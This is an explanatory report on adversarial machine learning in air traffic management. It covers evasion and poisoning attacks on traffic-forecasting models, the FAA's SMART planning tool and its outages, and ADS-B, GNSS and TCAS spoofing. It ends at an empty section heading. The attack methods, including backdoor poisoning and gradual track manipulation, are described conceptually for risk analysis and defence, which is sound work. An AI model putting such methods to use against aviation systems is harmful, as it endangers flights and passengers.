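# Adversarial machine learning in air traffic management and how aviation authorities regulate it

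## What is an adversarial input, and how does air traffic management work?

Air traffic management (ATM) is the group of services that keep aircraft apart and balance traffic against the capacity of airspace and airports. Controllers and traffic planners use software that tracks aircraft, predicts their paths and warns of problems. Some of the newer software uses machine learning, which fits a mathematical function to recorded data, while older software follows rules that an engineer wrote. Machine learning software makes ordinary mistakes, but someone who can influence its data may also be able to cause a mistake deliberately by choosing an input that produces a wrong output, sometimes with a change too small to notice. Such an input is called an adversarial input, and adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them.

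Aviation regulators approach the problem with methods developed for an earlier kind of technology. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledges in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* of July 2024 that conventional techniques assume that a designer can explain every aspect of a system, and that such explanations are harder to give for a system that learned its task.

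### The three layers that keep aircraft apart

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defines a "conflict" as any situation in which an aircraft may come closer to a hazard than the separation minimum allows. The hazard is usually another aircraft, but it can also be terrain, bad weather or the turbulent wake of a large jet. ICAO's *ATM Operational Concept Document* (2003), which became the *Global Air Traffic Management Operational Concept* (2005), divides conflict management into three layers. In practice, the first works over days to hours, the second over minutes, and the third over seconds.

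The earliest layer is meant to prevent conflicts from arising. Much of it is traffic flow management, in which planners compare the flights airlines want to operate with the number each airport and block of airspace can handle. They work from schedules, flight plans, weather forecasts and capacity estimates. Where demand is too high, they delay departures or change routes, usually after talking to the airlines. SMART, the FAA's AI-supported planning tool, is part of this layer. Planners make most of these decisions before take-off, although ICAO also allows for strategic changes during long flights.

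Separation, the next layer, is the controller's job. Over most of a radar-covered route, controllers commonly keep aircraft five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. ICAO breaks the task into four steps, which the controller repeats while the aircraft is in the sector: detect a conflict from current positions and predicted paths, work out a solution, pass it to the pilots, and check that they carry it out. ICAO also insists that everyone know in advance who is responsible for separating an aircraft from each hazard. This "separator" is either the airspace user or the organisation providing the service. Software that proposes a turn is neither, so using it does not change who is responsible.

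Controllers track traffic using radar, flight plans, pilots' radio reports and, increasingly, Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B). An aircraft with ADS-B determines its position by satellite navigation and broadcasts it roughly every second, along with its identity, altitude and speed, to ground stations and other aircraft. The system is called "dependent" because it relies on the aircraft to report its own position, which radar measures from the ground. Because the message carries no proof of who sent it, ADS-B is open to spoofing, in which someone sends false signals that a receiver accepts as real.

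If separation fails, aircraft rely on onboard collision avoidance equipment, usually the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate how soon they will meet. Some tens of seconds before then, it warns the crew, and then it displays an instruction to climb or descend. Pilots follow that instruction even if a controller has just told them to do something else. The standards for ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, already replace hand-designed scenarios with weighted risk models that the FAA describes as products of machine learning.

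These layers are meant to fail separately. ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003) explains that collision avoidance must not depend on the components that provide separation, and that calculations of how safe separation is must not count on it. A controller's tool therefore has to be safe enough without TCAS. The layers also help protect against attacks, because a manipulated traffic forecast would contribute to a collision only if first the controller and then the equipment in two cockpits failed to prevent it. But this protection depends on the layers using independent data, and a false ADS-B broadcast can reach a controller's screen and a cockpit display at the same time.

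### How a trained model turns inputs into outputs

In its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines a model as a function with adjustable parameters that maps inputs to outputs. Training sets the parameters, and EASA calls running the trained model on new data "inference".

A model might warn controllers when a sector, the block of airspace that one team of them handles, is about to become too busy. Its input might be a list of 200 numbers, such as how many aircraft are heading for the sector from each direction, how fast the wind is at various heights, and how late the morning's departures are running. The simplest model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and raises a warning if the total is above zero. To find the weights, developers collect data from past hours, including whether the sector became overloaded. A training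 program runs the model on each hour, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, the model gives the right answer for most of the past hours, and the developers hope it will do so for future ones.

A neural network chains many such weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between them, so it can represent far more complicated patterns. It may have millions of weights, none of which has an obvious meaning by itself.

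### Attacks and ordinary failures

Bad predictions usually have no malicious cause. The model may have learned from too few examples, or conditions may have changed since training. If an airport opens a runway, or a war closes a neighbouring country's airspace, traffic stops resembling the training records. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. EASA warns that data from a different time or place than the training data is likely to be "out of distribution" in this sense.

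In an attack, someone causes the model's error on purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by when they happen. Evasion attacks change the inputs to a trained model while it is in use. Poisoning attacks happen during training, when the attacker adds or alters training data or tampers with the model itself. Some poisoning makes the model worse at everything, which ordinary accuracy checks tend to reveal. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which is harder to find because the model behaves normally until an input contains a pattern that the attacker chose in advance.

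Retraining gives a poisoner another chance to corrupt a model. Vassilev and colleagues cite work on detectors that protect industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant as its equipment drifts, and an attacker who imitates a corrupted sensor during that period can get the detector to treat a later attack as normal. A traffic model retrained every few months on recent flights would, in principle, have the same weakness. It therefore matters whether a model keeps learning during operation or stays frozen between releases. The FAA calls these "learning" and "learned" AI and wants separate assurance methods for them.

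A model's output alone often doesn't show whether an error came from an attack or an accident. A forecast that misses an overload looks the same whether a thunderstorm or a saboteur caused the error. Vassilev and colleagues leave flaws such as plain inaccuracy out of their taxonomy because such flaws involve no adversary. The distinction between attack and accident matters most for estimating risk. An engineer can run a model on a year of traffic, count the errors and expect a similar rate the next year if the traffic is similar. That count is little help in predicting errors under attack, because an attacker looks for the rare inputs that the year of traffic never contained.

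### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

Security researchers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and access. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker may aim to make the system unavailable, make its output wrong, or extract private information from it. In *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures*, Pauling, Gimson and colleagues (2022) separate attacks that cause false alarms from attacks that hide something real. With the sector model, a false alarm would delay flights unnecessarily, and a hidden overload would leave a controller with too many aircraft. Repeated false alarms could also lead planners to ignore the tool.

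An attacker's knowledge of a model can range from "white-box", where the attacker has its design, weights and training data, to "black-box", where the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. Researchers study the white-box case mainly to understand the worst case. Keeping a model secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute and develop an attack on it that will often work on the real model too. Vassilev and colleagues report that when attackers can query the model, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Outsiders can't query a planning tool on an authority's internal network, but they could build a rough substitute for a traffic model from widely available public records of past flights.

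An attacker's access is the part of the system they can tamper with. Pauling and colleagues trace the data from the sensors through processing and the model to the system that acts on the output, and each stage is a possible point of entry. Someone with a radio transmitter might influence the signals a receiver picks up but be unable to alter a weather file. A dishonest supplier could tamper with a model without touching live data.

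### The evasion problem as a formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write evasion as a search for the largest loss within a limit:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here *x* is the genuine input, *y* the correct answer, *θ* the model's weights and *L* the loss. The attacker picks *δ*, a list of changes to add to the input. The condition under "max" means that no single change may be larger than *ε*, which represents the limit of what the attacker can do without detection. In the full formula of Mądry and colleagues, this maximum sits inside a minimum over *θ*, meaning that the developer looks for the weights that minimize the loss the attacker can cause.

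The best attack on a model that only adds up weighted inputs can be written in one line. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observe that it moves every input by the full *ε*, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. The small effects then all change the score in the same direction, so with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the score moves by *ε* × *m* × *n*.

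The sector model might have 200 inputs with weights of average size 0.05, each input scaled so that 1 is its usual day-to-day variation. If the count of aircraft from the north normally varies by ten, a change of 0.1 is one aircraft. Changing one input by 0.1 moves the score by only about 0.005, but changing all 200 in the right directions moves it by 0.1 × 0.05 × 200 = 1.0. An hour that scored −0.6, clearly "no overload", would then score +0.4, and the model would raise a warning. Somebody who checked the inputs one at a time would find only small changes, such as an extra aircraft or a slightly stronger wind, and none would look odd.

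Random errors of the same size have almost no effect. If each input moved up or down by 0.1 at random, the effects would mostly cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.07. The deliberate change shifts it about fourteen times as much. This is why a model can cope well with noisy sensors and still be easy to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same thing with handwritten digits. A neural network trained on randomly disturbed images still got 86.2% of the adversarial ones wrong, compared with 89.4% for a network without that training.

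The closer a score is to the decision threshold, the smaller the change an attacker needs. A formula in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the equal change to every input that exactly reverses a linear score. This change is 0.12 per input for the hour that scored −0.6 and 0.02 for an hour that scored −0.1. For the change to count as an attack, the correct answer must also stay the same. If the extra aircraft are real and fill the sector, the warning is right and there has been no attack.

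Researchers dispute how far this arithmetic explains the vulnerability of neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and used that idea to build a fast attack that worked on several kinds of model. But in the experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), networks were less linear between a normal input and its adversarial version than in a random direction, which contradicts this explanation. The attack may therefore work on networks for a different reason. This objection doesn't apply to the sector example, because its model is linear by construction.

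### Why real aviation data restricts the attacker

The example let the attacker set 200 numbers freely, which no real attacker could do. Aircraft are bound by physics, so a track that jumps sideways or climbs faster than any airliner can is recognizably false. The inputs also depend on one another. One additional flight raises the count in every sector it crosses, at times that depend on its speed, so an attacker cannot raise one count and lower the next at will. Radar, flight plans and the pilot's voice reports may also contradict a false ADS-B position. Finally, an attacker can usually change only some of the inputs. One who controls 20 of the 200 can move the score by 0.1, which leaves the hour's score at −0.5 and the model's answer unchanged.

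Research on computer security supports this reasoning. Vassilev and colleagues describe two studies of attacks on network-security classifiers, whose inputs must also obey rules. In both studies, methods from image recognition produced adversarial inputs that could not exist in practice. Attacks designed to follow the rules did succeed, so such restrictions make evasion harder but still possible. If an experiment let the attacker edit every input freely, its success rate is best treated as an upper limit on what the same method would achieve against a working ATM system.

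Real attackers may not keep their changes within *ε*. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. The small bound comes from image research, where the change was meant to be invisible to a person. In ATM, nobody looks at most of the numbers that enter a forecast, so a crudely falsified value may work if it is physically plausible and no other source contradicts it.

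### Four terms from regulation

Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when something disturbs its inputs, by accident or on purpose. EASA explicitly counts adversarial cases as adverse conditions. The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as ranges of traffic, weather and geography. The FAA uses "safety assurance" to mean all the activities and documents that justify confidence that the risks are acceptable. Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a product or organisation meets its requirements.

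The operational design domain is important in European thinking, although *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, criticizes the lack of further guidance for developers on how to define one. An attack need not involve an outlier, which EASA defines as an input with at least one value outside its permitted range. In the sector example, all 200 values stay well inside their ranges, so a check of each range would pass the manipulated hour as normal. EASA also asks developers, in its definition of the operational design domain, to consider how the parameters depend on one another. A check on those relationships would be more likely to detect that the winds, delays and aircraft counts no longer fit together.

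## Which AI tools are entering air traffic management?

The FAA's planning tool SMART is the best-documented case of AI in daily use in air traffic management. Since 10 November 2026 it has covered the airspace of all 22 US en route centres, whose controllers direct aircraft at high altitude between airports. It produces advice about routes and departure times. Other machine learning tools support controllers' work more directly by transcribing radio calls, monitoring runways through cameras or proposing ways to separate aircraft. Most of these are still in research or trials.

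### What SMART takes in and what it recommends

SMART combines about 200 streams of data. The U.S. Department of Transportation's launch announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control* (2026), gives weather patterns, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing as examples. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, adds airline schedules, airport capacity and airspace conditions. A single stream, such as a weather feed, can carry thousands of values, so SMART has far more inputs than the imaginary sector model, which has 200.

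The software uses these data to forecast traffic demand and capacity in each part of the airspace. Congestion is likely where demand exceeds capacity. The FAA also writes that SMART identifies "potential conflicts", but it uses "conflict" more loosely than ICAO does. SMART mainly detects schedules that clash, such as too many flights due in the same sector in the same half hour.

Suppose forecasters expect thunderstorms to block the usual routes south of Washington at four in the afternoon. Flights that normally use them will need other routes, and neighbouring sectors may not have room for them all. A tool like SMART can show the overload that morning, while most aircraft are still at their gates. Planners can then send some flights further west or have them leave earlier. Ryan, in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (2026), reports that FAA staff can consider such changes hours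 or days ahead.

Several people see a SMART recommendation before it affects a flight. According to Pope's *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (2026), FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which manages traffic flow nationwide. The Command Center passes them to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act. Hurt reports in *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) that the reroutes then go to the airlines, which can also decline them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping flights separated, whichever route they take.

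These checks are less independent than they seem. According to the FAA, one benefit of SMART is that the agency, the airlines and other operators all work from one shared picture of schedules, weather and capacity. If a false value enters that picture, everyone who reviews the recommendation may see the same false value and would have to catch it from local knowledge or another system.

### How SMART relates to the Flow Management Data and Services system

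The FAA bought SMART together with a larger system, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS). According to the FAA's award announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), FMDS will be the Command Center's core technical system. It analyses flight plans, airline schedules and real-time position updates to estimate current and future traffic and the limits on capacity. SMART is "an enhancement within FMDS" that uses those data to coordinate schedules and flight paths before departure.

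The two overlap because FMDS also does some forecasting, using what the FAA calls "real-time predictive modeling" to plan local reroutes around severe weather. An error in the FMDS data could therefore affect both SMART's recommendations and FMDS's own reroutes.

The fact sheet describes a looser connection, in which SMART is a cloud-based planning layer that works alongside existing FAA systems. Both descriptions could be accurate if SMART first used data from older systems while FMDS was still in development. In June, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy described both platforms as software that the FAA and its contractor were about to start developing.

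### From three competitors to 22 centres

In April 2026 three companies were competing to build SMART. The FAA had not yet chosen one when Daleo reported in *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* that Air Space Intelligence was close to winning. Officials planned to start with en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above and hoped eventually to predict conditions up to six months ahead.

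The FAA announced the award to Air Space Intelligence on 22 June. The company was relatively small and, as NPR reported in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), had already made AI-enhanced software for flight dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers. The FAA gave no price in its announcement, but Ryan, in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026), puts the contract at $875 million over 12 years and describes it as broader than SMART, so that figure covers more than SMART alone.

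Limited operations began on 21 September, 91 days after the award, with flights at Reagan National, Washington Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. The existing airline product may explain part of that speed, and the company's chief executive called the technology "commercially proven". But forecasting is easier for one airline than for a country, because a dispatcher who moves ten flights barely changes national traffic, while a national tool can change the traffic it predicts. If planners follow the tool's advice often enough, they will cause a distribution shift, in which traffic no longer matches the tool's training data.

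In October the FAA extended SMART to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions, and on 10 November it announced the expansion to all 22 centres. *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the expansion came 50 days after the launch, although the FAA had planned a 90-day evaluation, and that two weeks later 24 House Democrats were still asking for proof of validation. The controllers' union told NPR that it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing the tool.

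### What the FAA's results measure

The FAA published its first results for SMART with the November expansion. By then, planners had used the tool to move 180 flights onto new routes. On average, each flight took 10 minutes less and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel, which adds up to about 30 hours and a little over 14,000 gallons. The 180 flights average fewer than four a day over the 50 days since the launch, compared with the more than 40,000 flights that U.S. controllers handle daily.

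Use of the tool seems to be concentrated on days with bad weather. Delta Air Lines told Hurt that 29 of its flights in Atlanta accepted SMART reroutes around weather on 4 November alone. It is unclear whether those flights are among the 180. Pope places all 180 in the Washington area, while Ryan gives the number without a region. Rebecca Guy, the FAA's chief technology officer, gave Hurt a national figure of more than 200 flights, with about the same average savings.

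The averages cover only flights that took a new route, and the FAA did not say what it compared them with. If it used each flight's original plan, the result will overstate SMART's benefit, because planners were sending aircraft around storms long before the tool existed and some of the 180 flights would probably have got a better route anyway. A fairer test would compare similar days with and without SMART and count any delay the rerouted flights caused to others.

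The figures also don't show how often SMART predicted an overload that never came, or missed one that did. The closest thing to an error rate is another figure from Delta, which said that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86%. A high acceptance rate doesn't show that the tool was right, because managers who rarely look closely would also accept most of its recommendations. Since all the figures come from ordinary operations, they can't show how SMART would perform if someone fed it false data.

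### Which parts of SMART are machine learning?

The FAA has published little about how SMART works. The FAA writes in its fact sheet that the tool predicts traffic flows "using AI", and the U.S. Department of Transportation refers to an "AI-supported engine" that brings the data together. Neither description includes the type of model, its training data or how its developers tested it. "AI" can also refer to methods that involve no learning.

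SMART's work has roughly three parts, and some need machine learning more than others. Collecting 200 data streams in one place mostly takes conventional software. Once the forecasts exist, an optimization program can search for the best set of routes using rules that an engineer wrote. Learning from past records helps most with forecasting, because nobody can write down a complete rule for how a storm over Virginia will affect departures from New York. The FAA also links forecasting with AI in its description of SMART. At least some of the forecasts therefore probably come from trained models, but this is an inference from general practice.

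If SMART's forecasts come from trained models, the evasion and poisoning attacks in the research literature are relevant to it. If they come from fixed formulas, an attacker could still mislead SMART with false data but would have no training process to corrupt.

The FAA also writes that SMART "continuously updates forecasts" during the day. This probably means that the software reruns its calculations as new data arrive, which it could do without further training. If the model does keep learning, it would be "learning" rather than "learned" AI in the FAA's terms, and an attacker would have more chances to poison its training data.

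### The outages of 21 September and 13 November

FAA communications equipment had two large failures in SMART's first two months, one on launch day and the other three days after its national expansion. The evidence in both cases points to cables and network hardware, though the timing led reporters to ask whether the AI tool was to blame.

On 21 September a circuit blew at the FAA's facility in Philadelphia, which also handles traffic for Newark airport. Staff tried to switch to a backup line and found that a construction crew had cut it by accident. The FAA had to pause flights in the Northeast, including at Kennedy and LaGuardia airports in New York. Duffy said the crew worked for the railway company Amtrak. According to NPR, Reuters later reported that it was a New Jersey Transit crew, and Amtrak denied responsibility.

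The second failure was far larger. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, radio and radar data became unstable, and the problem spread to 17 of the 22 en route centres. The FAA stopped departures nationwide as a precaution while more than 3,500 aircraft were in the air. The ground stop lasted from about 3:54 p.m. until 8:15, as Ryan reported in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, including some with other direct causes, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026).

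FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford explained the cause of the ground stop to Congress on 1 December. According to the Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), technicians failed to install a new network device in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. They returned on 13 November and again had trouble configuring it because of a flaw in the fibre optic line, but a technician forced the installation through. The device then set off a cascade of messages on a backup copper line, which spread through the network and reached about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to CNN's *Cause of U.S. FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified* (2026). The network stabilised after the contractor, L3Harris, blocked the Arkansas site and a second one in Amarillo, Texas.

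The companies involved disagree about whose fault the outage was, but neither account involves SMART. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which it says a recent change from copper to fibre made worse. Antonio Neri, chief executive of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the device, says the device worked as L3Harris had configured it, with a feature switched on that the job did not require. *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* (Ryan, 2026) reports both positions.

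Duffy had ruled SMART out on the evening of the ground stop, before anyone knew the cause. He said that it only provides recommendations and has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that process radar data and display aircraft to controllers near airports and en route. The FAA later gave a similar reason, that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Duffy's argument relied on SMART's design, not on evidence about the failure. He also said that evening that newly installed digital equipment had kept working while older systems struggled, which turned out to be incomplete, because investigators later traced the flood to a newly installed device. The later account of the router is better evidence for clearing SMART because it explains the failure without involving SMART.

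The FAA also found no sign of a cyberattack. The flood of connection requests started by accident at a single remote site, but an attacker might produce one deliberately to make a network unavailable. Both outages also involved trouble with a backup line, which is independent of the primary only if no single cause can disable both. In September the spare line was already cut when staff needed it, and in November the controllers' primary and backup lines both became unreliable.

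Because SMART is separate from the control systems, it could not easily have caused the outage, but the outage may still have affected SMART. A planning tool that relies on schedules and aircraft positions will make poor forecasts when thousands of flights are cancelled and radar data are intermittent, partly because its training records contain almost no days like that. The House Democrats who wrote to the FAA on 24 November asked what would keep air traffic control running if SMART itself failed.

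### Tools for controllers, towers and cockpits

European researchers are working on assistants that would work more directly with the controller or pilot than SMART does. EASA (2025) included three such projects in the agenda of its AI Days conference that August, all from SESAR 3, the European Union's research programme for air traffic management. Collins Aerospace presented JARVIS, which develops separate digital assistants for tower controllers, pilots and airport staff. Honeywell presented DARWIN, which is mainly for the cockpit, where an assistant would share tasks with the pilots. Neither JARVIS nor DARWIN is an operational product.

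The third project, SynthAIR, would affect controllers less directly. Its researchers, from the Norwegian institute SINTEF, build models that generate artificial air traffic data, which developers can use where real records are scarce. If many developers trained their models on the same artificial data, a flaw in the generator could affect all of them.

Digital towers, where cameras around the airfield replace the view from the window, are further along. The controller may work in another city. Sweden opened the first digital tower in 2015, and London City Airport moved to remote control in 2021. A digital tower can operate without machine learning, but software that recognizes what is in the camera images usually relies on it. NATS, the main UK air traffic control company, began testing such software at Heathrow in 2019. Low cloud can hide the runways from the top of Heathrow's tower, and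 the software was meant to alert controllers when an arriving aircraft had left the runway. NATS also worked with Singapore's aviation authority on a prototype digital tower for Changi Airport.

Speech recognition software turns radio calls into text and then picks out the aircraft's call sign, the type of instruction and any number, such as a new altitude. It can enter these details in the controller's electronic records and flag a pilot's reply that doesn't match the instruction. HAAWAII, a research project led by the German Aerospace Center, developed these functions with radio recordings from NATS and its Icelandic counterpart.

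Software that detects conflicts between aircraft has been in service for years, mostly without machine learning. It projects each aircraft's path from its position, flight plan and performance, and marks pairs that are predicted to come too close. NATS has used one such tool, iFACTS, which looks up to 18 minutes ahead, since 2011. ERAM has a similar function. Engineers wrote the rules, so they can trace why the software raised or missed a warning, but false position data can still cause errors.

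Researchers are now trying to train software that resolves conflicts by itself, rather than only detecting them. In Project Bluebird, NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter test AI agents in a detailed simulation of English airspace. Such an agent would do part of the controller's job, so its errors would be more serious than those of a planning tool, but it is much further from use.

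The table compares these tools. Its last column is a judgement based on what each tool does, assuming that the people in the "human role" column don't notice the error.

| Function | Status | Time horizon | Human role | Worst plausible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic flow planning (SMART) | In use across all 22 US en route centres | Hours to days; months in FAA plans | FAA specialists, the Command Center and local managers review; airlines can decline | Overloaded sectors, or needless delays across a region |
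| Conflict detection by fixed rules (iFACTS, ERAM) | In use, mostly without machine learning | Up to about 20 minutes | Controller decides what to do | A missed conflict that leads to a loss of separation |
| Conflict resolution by AI agents (Project Bluebird) | Research in simulation | Minutes | Researchers supervise; the role in any future service is open | An instruction that puts two aircraft on converging paths |
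| Image recognition in digital towers (Heathrow trial) | Camera towers in use; Heathrow's recognition software tested in a trial | Seconds | Controller gives every clearance | A landing clearance for an occupied runway |
| Speech recognition (HAAWAII) | Research | Seconds | Controller corrects the text | A wrong altitude in the records, or a misheard instruction that nobody catches |
| Assistants for tower controllers (JARVIS) | Research | Seconds to minutes | Controller supervises the assistant | Wrong advice that contributes to a runway collision |
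| Assistants for pilots (DARWIN) | Research | Seconds to minutes | Pilots supervise the assistant | Wrong information at a busy moment in flight |
| Artificial training data (SynthAIR) | Research | Before a tool enters service | Developers check the data | The same hidden flaw in several models |

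## How could false data reach these models?

A traffic planning tool and a conflict detector depend on different data, so an attacker would need different access to corrupt each. Aircraft positions arrive by radio within seconds. Schedules, flight plans and weather forecasts travel over computer networks, often hours before the flights they concern. Training data and software come from suppliers, sometimes years before a controller uses the tool.

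### False ADS-B messages

Anyone with a transmitter in range of a receiver can send it an ADS-B message, since the format is public and the receiver can't check who sent it. *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (Ying, Mazer and colleagues, 2019) considers two kinds of attacker. An attacker on the ground replays old messages or invents "ghost" aircraft, while an attacker in a real aircraft broadcasts another aircraft's identity.

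Slow changes to a real track are harder to notice than a ghost aircraft. In *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025), Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues study "gradual attacks", in which each message moves the reported altitude, speed or heading a little further from the truth. The attacker also suppresses the aircraft's genuine messages; otherwise, the receiver would get two contradictory tracks for one aircraft. Ngamboé and colleagues consider this suppression plausible, but it is much harder than sending a false message.

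Controllers' systems usually combine ADS-B with radar. Secondary radar queries an aircraft's transponder and works out where the reply came from, so a ghost aircraft that exists only in ADS-B messages has no matching radar track. A rotating radar updates each position every 5 to 12 seconds. Radar doesn't expose a real aircraft that broadcasts a false identity, because there is an aircraft at the reported position. Radar is also hard to provide over oceans and mountains, where ADS-B is most useful.

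Multilateration checks an aircraft's reported position against the times its message reaches different ground stations. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond. If an aircraft reports a position 30 kilometres closer to station A than to station B, its message should reach A 100 microseconds before B. A message from a transmitter halfway between the stations would reach both at the same moment, which contradicts the reported position. With enough stations, the time differences give the transmitter's actual position.

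*VizADS-B* (Akerman, Habler and Shabtai, 2019) reviews the limits of such checks. Multilateration needs several ground stations, and an attacker with several transmitters can imitate the expected differences in arrival time. Another method measures the Doppler shift, the change in a signal's frequency caused by the aircraft's motion, but it also needs ground stations. Cryptographic signatures would let receivers reject messages from unknown senders. They would require a new message format and a way to manage keys for aircraft worldwide, and a stolen key would defeat them.

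Most of the evidence that ADS-B spoofing works comes from experiments. Ying and colleagues sent false messages over a cable or inside a shielded basement chamber so that no signal would escape.

### Satellite navigation interference

A correctly working ADS-B transmitter will broadcast a false position if the aircraft's satellite navigation receiver calculates one. Spoofing causes this by imitating satellite signals, sometimes without triggering any cockpit warning. Jamming drowns out the signals, and the crew usually notices at once because systems stop working. The *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, lists false ADS-B position reports among the effects of such interference and links them to the risk of a mid-air collision.

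Signatures on ADS-B messages wouldn't help here, because the aircraft would sign the false position as its own. Radar and multilateration would still help, because they locate the aircraft without using the position it reports.

This kind of interference happens every day near some conflict zones. Sweden and five neighbouring countries told ICAO that Russian jamming and spoofing had disrupted nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*. In April, the interference affected more than 27% of flights in the region, and over 40% in some areas. IATA, using aircraft recordings that cover more of the world, reported 28.1 GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025.

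The closest figure for 2026 also comes from IATA. In *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, its head of operations, Careen, says signal-loss events have increased by 60% since 2023. The rate per flight rose by about 43% between 2023 and 2025, so some of the 60% increase may come from an increase in recorded flights or from events in 2026.

IATA counts lost signals, which leave a gap in the data. Its numbers give little idea of how many aircraft broadcast a wrong position, and IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing. Its data on recovery are more worrying for model developers. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers exposed to interference often needed more than 30 minutes to recover. An airliner at cruising speed covers over 200 nautical miles in that time, so it can carry the fault into airspace where the developers never expected it.

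Western Europe and the United States have had cases too. On 9 November 2026, suspected GPS jamming affected dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and nearby airspace (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*). GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* describes spoofing around Dallas in 2022 that confused controllers and delayed more than 230 departures. Pilots switched to ground-based navigation and radar guidance. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also says the FAA can investigate such events only after someone reports them.

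EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will persist for the foreseeable future. In July, EASA (2026) added standard phrases for pilots and controllers to its safety bulletin. An ICAO panel is developing a way for aircraft to report the state of their satellite reception in ADS-B messages. A traffic model could use that information to give a doubtful position less weight, if the receiver had detected the interference.

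### The false collision alerts near Washington

In the first week of March 2025, TCAS equipment on airliners and Coast Guard aircraft near Reagan National Airport produced ten false resolution advisories, which are instructions to pilots for avoiding a collision. Three aircraft broke off their landings. Representatives Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson gave these figures in a letter that drew on an FAA briefing (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Some crews received instructions to descend to avoid a nonexistent aircraft above them. A collision near the same airport had killed 67 people a month earlier.

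The FAA analysed radio signals in the area and traced the alerts to a Secret Service anti-drone system at a nearby military site. According to the letter, the FAA had approved the system for a particular frequency range, with filters to protect neighbouring frequencies, but the Secret Service operated it outside those limits without giving notice.

Officials disagreed about what the system was doing. FlightGlobal reported that at a Senate hearing on 27 March, Senator Ted Cruz blamed improper testing by the Secret Service and the Navy on 1 March, and the acting head of the FAA confirmed his account. According to Flying, the Secret Service denied testing any drone system in the capital region that day. The denial and the FAA's signal analysis could both be right if the Secret Service had switched the system on to counter a suspected drone, but then Cruz would have been wrong to call it a test.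 In April, Larsen and Thompson asked whether the system was being tested or used against a suspected drone.

The case matters even though TCAS contains no trained model, because the unwanted signals reached the last layer of protection and crews changed what they were doing within seconds. Nobody has suggested that the Secret Service meant to deceive pilots, but researchers have produced similar effects on purpose, though only in tests. The University of Genoa's *Serious vulnerabilities discovered in the anti-collision system of airliners* describes how researchers made non-existent aircraft appear on TCAS displays. A January 2025 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, classes the underlying weakness as reliance on untrusted inputs.

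### Flight plans, weather and airline data

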